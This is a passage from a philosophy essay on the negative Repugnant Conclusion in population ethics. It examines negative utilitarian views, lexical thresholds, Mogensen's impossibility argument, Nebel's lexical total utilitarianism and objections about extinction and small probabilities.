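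Thornley himself proposes recording happiness and suffering separately and leaving the exchange rate between them imprecise. In his example, the weight on happiness can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and suffering gets the rest. A life with 6 units of suffering is then bad if it has less than 4 units of happiness and good only if it has more than 9. An extra hangnail will not turn an eventful life from good to bad. Blank lives are exactly neutral, so adding them can't cancel out good or bad changes elsewhere. But a life that contains only the pain of one hangnail is bad at every exchange rate, so enough of these lives are worse than any population in agony. Thornley accepts this, but points out that such a life is very unlike a dull human one, in which boredom would itself be a kind of suffering.

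### Accepting the conclusion

The alternative is to accept the negative Repugnant Conclusion. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson saw nothing repugnant in it in 2005, but their view may not be typical. They defend a positive critical level, and Huemer notes that in 2004 they also embraced the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. Anyone who can accept that many good lives are worse than agony will accept the same claim about many bad ones. Acceptance also has wider support from Spears and Budolfson's *Repugnant conclusions*, which shows that every social welfare function, whether or not it adds up welfare, implies at least one of several repugnant conclusions. If no theory avoids them all, implying one is a weaker reason to reject a theory.

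Huemer defends Parfit's conclusion and does not discuss the negative one, but he endorses the total view, which implies both. He gives several reasons why our intuitions mislead us. We tend to ask which world we would rather live in, which leaves out how many people live there. We also cannot picture large numbers, so a billion feels much like a million. And we underestimate how small amounts build up. For example, a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick. These reasons apply equally to bad lives, and one of his examples is already about harms. Many people think that a single death is worse than any number of mild headaches, yet few would accept a drastically lower speed limit, which would save lives and cause only inconvenience.

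Huemer's point about lives near zero applies less well to the Negative Repugnant Conclusion. He thinks we underrate slightly good lives because we imagine being bored by them. If we also underrate slightly bad lives, they seem worse than they are. That should make that conclusion seem less repugnant than it really is, so the bias could not explain why people reject it.

Huemer's main positive argument is a version of the mere addition paradox. Its negative counterpart has the same conflict over equality as the mirrored paradox. The principle he relies on applies only to changes that increase total welfare, average welfare and equality together.

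Huemer also argues that the duration of a benefit matters at least as much as its intensity, and the number of people who receive it at least as much as its duration. It follows that doubling a population can make up for halving its average welfare. He states this only for positive welfare. A negative version would need the premise that two people suffering for five minutes each is at least as bad as one person suffering just as intensely for ten. Egalitarians have an extra reason to accept the positive version, since they prefer to spread benefits around, but their concern for equality counts against the negative premise, because it seems worse for one person to bear all the suffering.

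Huemer's argument is the simplest and carries over best to the negative case. He reasons that worthwhile lives are good, that more of them is better, and that their value does not shrink as their number grows, so enough of them can exceed any given amount of value. The negative version replaces the first steps with the negative mere addition principle, which few people dispute. Huemer treats it as common ground that creating another miserable person is just as bad however many there already are, and he uses this to argue that the value of happy lives does not diminish either. So the negative argument can start from a premise whose positive counterpart needs a defense. Someone who grants that premise and still rejects the conclusion has to deny that the badness of agony is a finite amount on the same scale.

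## Negative utilitarianism and suffering that cannot be outweighed

Negative utilitarians give more weight to suffering than to happiness, or give weight only to suffering. Although they care so much about agony, most versions of their view imply the negative Repugnant Conclusion, because giving extra weight to all suffering doesn't change how agony compares with mild discomfort.

### Strong and weak versions

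Arrhenius and Bykvist call a view *strong* negativism if only suffering counts, and *weak* negativism if happiness also counts, but for less. Each kind has several versions:

| Version | What makes an outcome better | Implies the negative Repugnant Conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, total suffering | Less suffering in total | Yes |
| Strong, with a level | Less suffering below some level; milder suffering doesn't count | No |
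| Weak, weighted | A higher total, after multiplying all suffering by a fixed number | Yes |
| Weak, total suffering first | Less suffering in total, with happiness as a tie-breaker | Yes |
| Weak, worst-off first | A better life for the worst-off person, then for the second worst-off, and so on | No |

The first version goes back to Karl Popper, who claimed in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that pleasure cannot outweigh pain. On this view, happy lives add no value, so a population of lives barely worth living is no better for being huge. Teo Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, adds that such lives presumably contain some troubles, which makes a larger population of them worse. Avoiding Parfit's conclusion depends on that assumption, because if the excellent lives contain a little pain and the muzak-and-potatoes lives contain none, the muzak-and-potatoes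 population is better on this view, whatever its size.

The negative conclusion follows as easily as on the total view, since 1,001 lives with one unit of suffering each contain more suffering than ten lives with 100 units each. Ajantaival grants this in a later essay, *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant* (2022), but argues that the result is less repugnant than the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which other people's pleasure outweighs some people's agony. That is a fair point about the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but it gives us no reason to believe that enough slightly bad lives could be worse than billions of lives in agony.

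Adding up suffering in this way also has troubling implications when no new people come into existence. Arrhenius and Bykvist imagine a scientist who can cure the common cold for a vast number of happy people, but only through experiments that cause a few subjects horrendous suffering. If enough people avoid a cold, total suffering falls, and the experiments are justified on this view. On all strong versions, extra happiness also has no value, even when no one suffers for it. It therefore does not matter whether a patient with a weak heart receives a new one and lives for many more happy, painless years.

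Weighting suffering more heavily does not help with the negative conclusion. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the ten lives of agony have a value of −10,000 and the 1,001 slightly bad lives have a value of −10,010. Every bad life has been multiplied by the same number, so their order stays the same. Comparisons between good lives don't change either, so the weighted view implies Parfit's conclusion too. (Arrhenius and Bykvist use the name "Negative Repugnant Conclusion" for two different claims, both about the good and bad moments within a single life.)

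The two versions that avoid the conclusion have other problems. If suffering milder than some level doesn't count, then adding slightly bad lives makes nothing worse, contrary to the negative mere addition principle. If the worst-off come first, the number of people suffering hardly matters. Arrhenius and Bykvist show this with a version that compares moments instead of lives. It ranks a life with one moment at −8 and any number of moments at −7 above a short life with moments at −9, −1 and −1.

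### Thresholds and small steps

A lexical threshold is more promising because it lets mild suffering count without letting it add up to something as bad as agony. Ajantaival's example is the point at which suffering becomes unbearable. Suffering beyond that point is worse than any amount of suffering short of it. Every slightly bad life still makes things worse, but no number of them is as bad as the agonising lives. This also answers the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's objection that views that add up suffering can prefer torture to a great many pinpricks. As Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* points out, many lexical views count the torture as worse than any number of pinpricks.

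The difficulty is that small steps lead from agony to slightly bad lives, and at some step no number of lives at the milder level can be worse than one life at the level before. If a sharp threshold lies between −50 and −49, a single life at −50 is worse than ten billion lives at −49. Baker makes this hard to accept with a sequence of lives of pure pain, each very slightly shorter or less painful than the one before. Baker argues that one life can be at least as bad as ten billion lives at another level only if the two levels are very far apart, and no two neighbours in the sequence are.

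An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, replies that nearly everyone already accepts one break of this kind, because they think a slightly bad state is worse than any number of neutral states, even though the difference between them is small. Baker rejects this comparison, I think rightly, because neutral lives contain nothing bad that could add up, whereas lives on both sides of the proposed threshold are terrible.

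Ajantaival suggests that the threshold might be a range instead of a point. Suffering would become unbearable by degrees, and wholly unbearable suffering would be worse than any amount of wholly bearable suffering, with a zone in between. But if we can rank every pair of populations, and the ranking is transitive, there must still be a break between two neighbouring levels of suffering somewhere in the zone. A range therefore helps only if some populations are incomparable. Thornley (2021), in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, presents a similar dilemma for good lives, in which either some life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or a great many populations are incomparable. He adds that views without thresholds face an analogous dilemma, so this one gives us little reason to prefer them.

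Nebel chooses incomparability and uses vagueness to explain the remaining oddity. There is no obvious point at which a slightly worse life stops being excellent, yet some lives are excellent and others are not. The same could be true of agony. Vagueness explains why nobody can say where the break is, but it is less clear that it explains how so much could depend on a difference nobody would notice.

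### From one threshold to another

Someone might accept a threshold between agony and mild suffering but still believe that enough happiness can make up for anything. Mogensen, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024 after circulating from 2022, shows that this combination is hard to maintain. His argument has five premises:

- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
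- Transitivity: if one population is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Separability: adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better.
- Denial of the negative Repugnant Conclusion: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
- Outweighing: whatever good lives we add to a population, adding enough bad lives along with them makes things worse overall, however slightly bad those lives are.

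Write [*T*] for one tortured life, [*B*] for one slightly bad life, and ≽ for "is at least as good as". The fourth premise gives us some number *m*, say ten billion, such that *m*[*T*] is worse than *n*[*B*] for every *n*. The first half of the proof shows that even *one* tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Suppose it were not. Then:

1. By completeness, there is some number *k*, say a million, for which [*T*] ≽ *k*[*B*].
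2. Add another tortured life to both sides: 2[*T*] ≽ *k*[*B*] + [*T*].
3. Go back to step 1 and add *k* slightly bad lives to both sides: *k*[*B*] + [*T*] ≽ 2*k*[*B*].
4. By transitivity, 2[*T*] ≽ 2*k*[*B*].
5. Repeating this gives 3[*T*] ≽ 3*k*[*B*], and eventually *m*[*T*] ≽ *mk*[*B*].

With these numbers, ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten quadrillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the fourth premise. So *n*[*B*] ≻ [*T*] for every *n*.

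The second half brings in happiness. Let *X* be any population and *Y* any group of good lives, however many and however blissful.

1. By outweighing, there is some *n* for which *X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *n*[*B*].
2. From the first half, *n*[*B*] ≻ [*T*], so by separability *X* + *Y* + *n*[*B*] ≻ *X* + *Y* + [*T*].
3. By transitivity, *X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + [*T*].

Therefore, no number of happy lives can offset a single tortured one. Mogensen calls this view "lexical threshold negative utilitarianism", a name he takes from Toby Ord. The proof derives the threshold between happiness and suffering from the threshold between two kinds of suffering. The first threshold does not appear in any of the premises.

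### Accepting the result

Some people find the result plausible in its own right. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a whole city's happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room, and a few citizens leave when they learn about it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child, not because readers think the child's suffering outweighs all the happiness. His reaction changes when he imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on the child, but that rescuing the child would destroy the city.

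The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that the child's misery is far from the worst possible suffering, and that destroying a city involves other evils. A fairer test of a claim about the value of populations is to ask whether creating both the city and the child would be better than creating neither.

The more serious worry is about extinction. In 1958, R. N. Smart objected to Popper that anyone who wants to minimise suffering should welcome a painless end to humanity. The objection is very damaging to views that add up all suffering, since even satisfying lives contain small pains. On a threshold view, small pains alone don't make extinction better. But Mogensen observes that some future people will almost certainly have lives bad enough to fall below a plausible threshold, in which case the view implies that it would be better if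 nobody else ever lived.

One reply is to set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. But the threshold in the proof is whatever depth of suffering we used in denying the negative Repugnant Conclusion. If we deny that conclusion only for almost unimaginable torment, we lose our reason for denying it for more familiar agony.

Mogensen also replies that a ranking of populations doesn't determine what we should do, and that we may have other reasons to preserve humanity. An essay by the Center for Reducing Suffering adds that killing, violated rights and frustrated preferences may be bad enough to count against extinction, at least if extinction is involuntary. Humanity might also reduce suffering in the future, for instance among wild animals, and if all sentient life disappeared, it might evolve again with worse results. The essay also questions whether extinction would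 be bad if everyone simply chose not to have children.

These replies stop the argument from recommending that anyone bring about extinction, but they don't change the ranking of outcomes. Suppose there are only two possible futures: one in which a trillion people flourish and one other person is tortured, and one in which nobody is born and nobody is killed. On the threshold view, the empty future is better. Many people will find that harder to believe than the negative Repugnant Conclusion.

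### Making room for incomparability

Mogensen says he cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Giving up separability, as Sider's GV does, would let the value of adding people depend on the distant past, and he quotes Parfit's remark that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

Completeness is easier to abandon, but the proof needs it only in the first half. Without it, we can still run the second half with *m* tortured lives instead of one, and conclude that no amount of happiness can offset *m* of them. Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10²⁸, so even if *m* is ten billion, only one in every billion billion people would be tortured.

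Adding even one tortured life never leaves the world at least as good as it was, however many blissful lives are added with it. Suppose instead that *X* + *Y* + [*T*] were at least as good as *X*. By outweighing, *X* is better than *X* + *Y* + *n*[*B*] for some *n*. It would follow that [*T*] ≽ *n*[*B*], and repeating the steps above would again contradict the fourth premise, this time without assuming completeness.

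We could instead weaken the fourth premise and claim that a population of slightly bad lives, however large, is never worse than ten billion tortured lives, but that the tortured lives aren't always worse either. If we can rank every pair of populations, then some number of slightly bad lives, say a trillion, must be exactly as bad as the ten billion tortured lives. By the negative mere addition principle, adding one more slightly bad life makes the trillion worse, and therefore worse than the ten billion tortured lives, which contradicts the weakened premise.

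So we must give up either the principle or completeness. Mogensen would give up completeness and say that the tortured lives are incomparable with any large enough number of slightly bad ones. Together with outweighing, this implies that if the future contains ten billion tortured lives, it would not be *worse* for all sentient life to end now, however many blissful lives that would prevent. This is milder than saying that extinction would be better, but still very far from what most people believe about a future in which almost everyone flourishes.

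We can also block the argument by accepting the negative Repugnant Conclusion. Mogensen takes his argument as a reason to accept that conclusion and to judge the total view a little less harshly.

### Lexical total utilitarianism

The remaining premise, outweighing, has received much less discussion than the others. The best-developed theory that rejects it is a version of the total view with two dimensions of welfare, which Nebel (2015) calls lexical total utilitarianism in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*. The important dimension might include friendship, knowledge and autonomy, while the trivial one includes mild pleasures and discomforts. To compare two populations, we add up each dimension separately and apply Carlson's dictionary ordering, so the trivial total only breaks ties.

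Suppose that an excellent life scores (1, 0), an agonising life (−1, 0), a life barely worth living (0, 1) and a slightly bad life (0, −1).

| Population | Important total | Trivial total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agonising lives | −10 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 slightly bad lives | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 1 excellent life and 1,000,000 slightly bad lives | 1 | −1,000,000 |

The ten agonising lives are worse than the million slightly bad ones, and would be worse than any number of them. For the same reason, no number of lives barely worth living is better than one excellent life. The theory therefore avoids both repugnant conclusions. It also satisfies the negative mere addition principle. Two excellent lives outweigh one agonising life, so the theory doesn't favour extinction merely because one life is agonising.

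The last row shows the drawback, which is that one excellent life makes it worthwhile to add any number of people whose lives are slightly bad. Mogensen points out that this could affect how we judge the actual world. About 20 billion chickens and perhaps 10,000 trillion ants are alive at any time. If many animals have lives that fall just short of being worth living, outweighing suggests that their numbers could make the world bad on balance. A lexical total utilitarian can say that the best human lives make up for all of them. Some will welcome this as a defence of optimism, but it looks suspiciously convenient for humans.

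Nebel finds the strict ordering too extreme, because it makes a single agonising life worse than any number of slightly bad ones. He would rather say this only of some larger number of agonising lives. The first half of Mogensen's proof shows that this is impossible if we keep completeness, transitivity and separability, so Nebel drops completeness and adds two thresholds, Δ on the important dimension and δ on the trivial one. A population that is ahead on the important dimension by more than Δ is better regardless of the trivial one. A population with a smaller lead is better as long as the ratio of its lead to its loss on the trivial dimension is greater than Δ/δ.

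If Δ is 5 and δ is 100, for example, six agonising lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. One agonising life is worse than up to 19 slightly bad lives and incomparable with 20 or more. Six excellent lives can still justify adding any number of slightly bad ones, but fewer than six no longer can.

Whether this works depends on what makes lives good and bad. Nebel admits that hedonists who don't rank some pleasures or pains above others cannot use it. The repugnant conclusions may also return within the important dimension. If a life could score −0.001 there, enough such lives would be worse than any given number of agonising ones. For good lives, Nebel can answer that autonomy or a meaningful life may not come in tiny amounts. This answer is less convincing for bad lives, because pain seems to come in tiny amounts, and it is unclear where it would cross from the trivial dimension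 to the important one.

Baker argues that it is worse to accept the negative Repugnant Conclusion and keep the lexical priority of excellent lives. Suppose that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of barely good lives. For any number of agonising lives, some number of slightly bad lives is worse, and some number of barely good lives can outweigh those slightly bad ones. The ten billion excellent lives are better than the barely good ones, so they also outweigh the agonising lives, however many there are. Baker calls this the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion.

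### Small chances of great suffering

Lexical views face a further objection about uncertain outcomes, which Nebel considers the most serious. In his version of a case from Huemer, one charity will certainly give millions of people a trivial benefit, such as a lollipop. Another has some probability of freeing enslaved children. If freeing the children takes priority however small its probability, we should give everything to projects that will almost certainly fail. If it takes priority only when it is certain, the lexical view never applies in practice.

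A cut-off in between leads to a paradox. Two charities might each fall just short of the cut-off but exceed it together, so we ought to give to both but not to either one alone. Nebel avoids this by making the view more permissive, so that we must support the important cause above some probability and may support either cause below it. He accepts that this still permits some strange choices, but argues that tiny probabilities cause problems for every theory that weighs outcomes by their probability.

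In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that enough barely noticeable harms are worse than one person's torture. A reader asks in the comments whether people who disagree would prefer ten years of annoying pain to a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ probability of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. If avoiding excruciating pain has strict priority at any probability, they must choose the ten years. Nebel's version is an improvement because it lets them choose either, but most of us would think that choosing the ten years is plainly a mistake.

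Another commenter rejects adding up suffering across people, arguing that suffering exists only for the individual who feels it and that each of the trillion dust specks lands in a different person's eye. This avoids the conclusion about dust specks but makes it harder to explain why two people in agony is worse than one.
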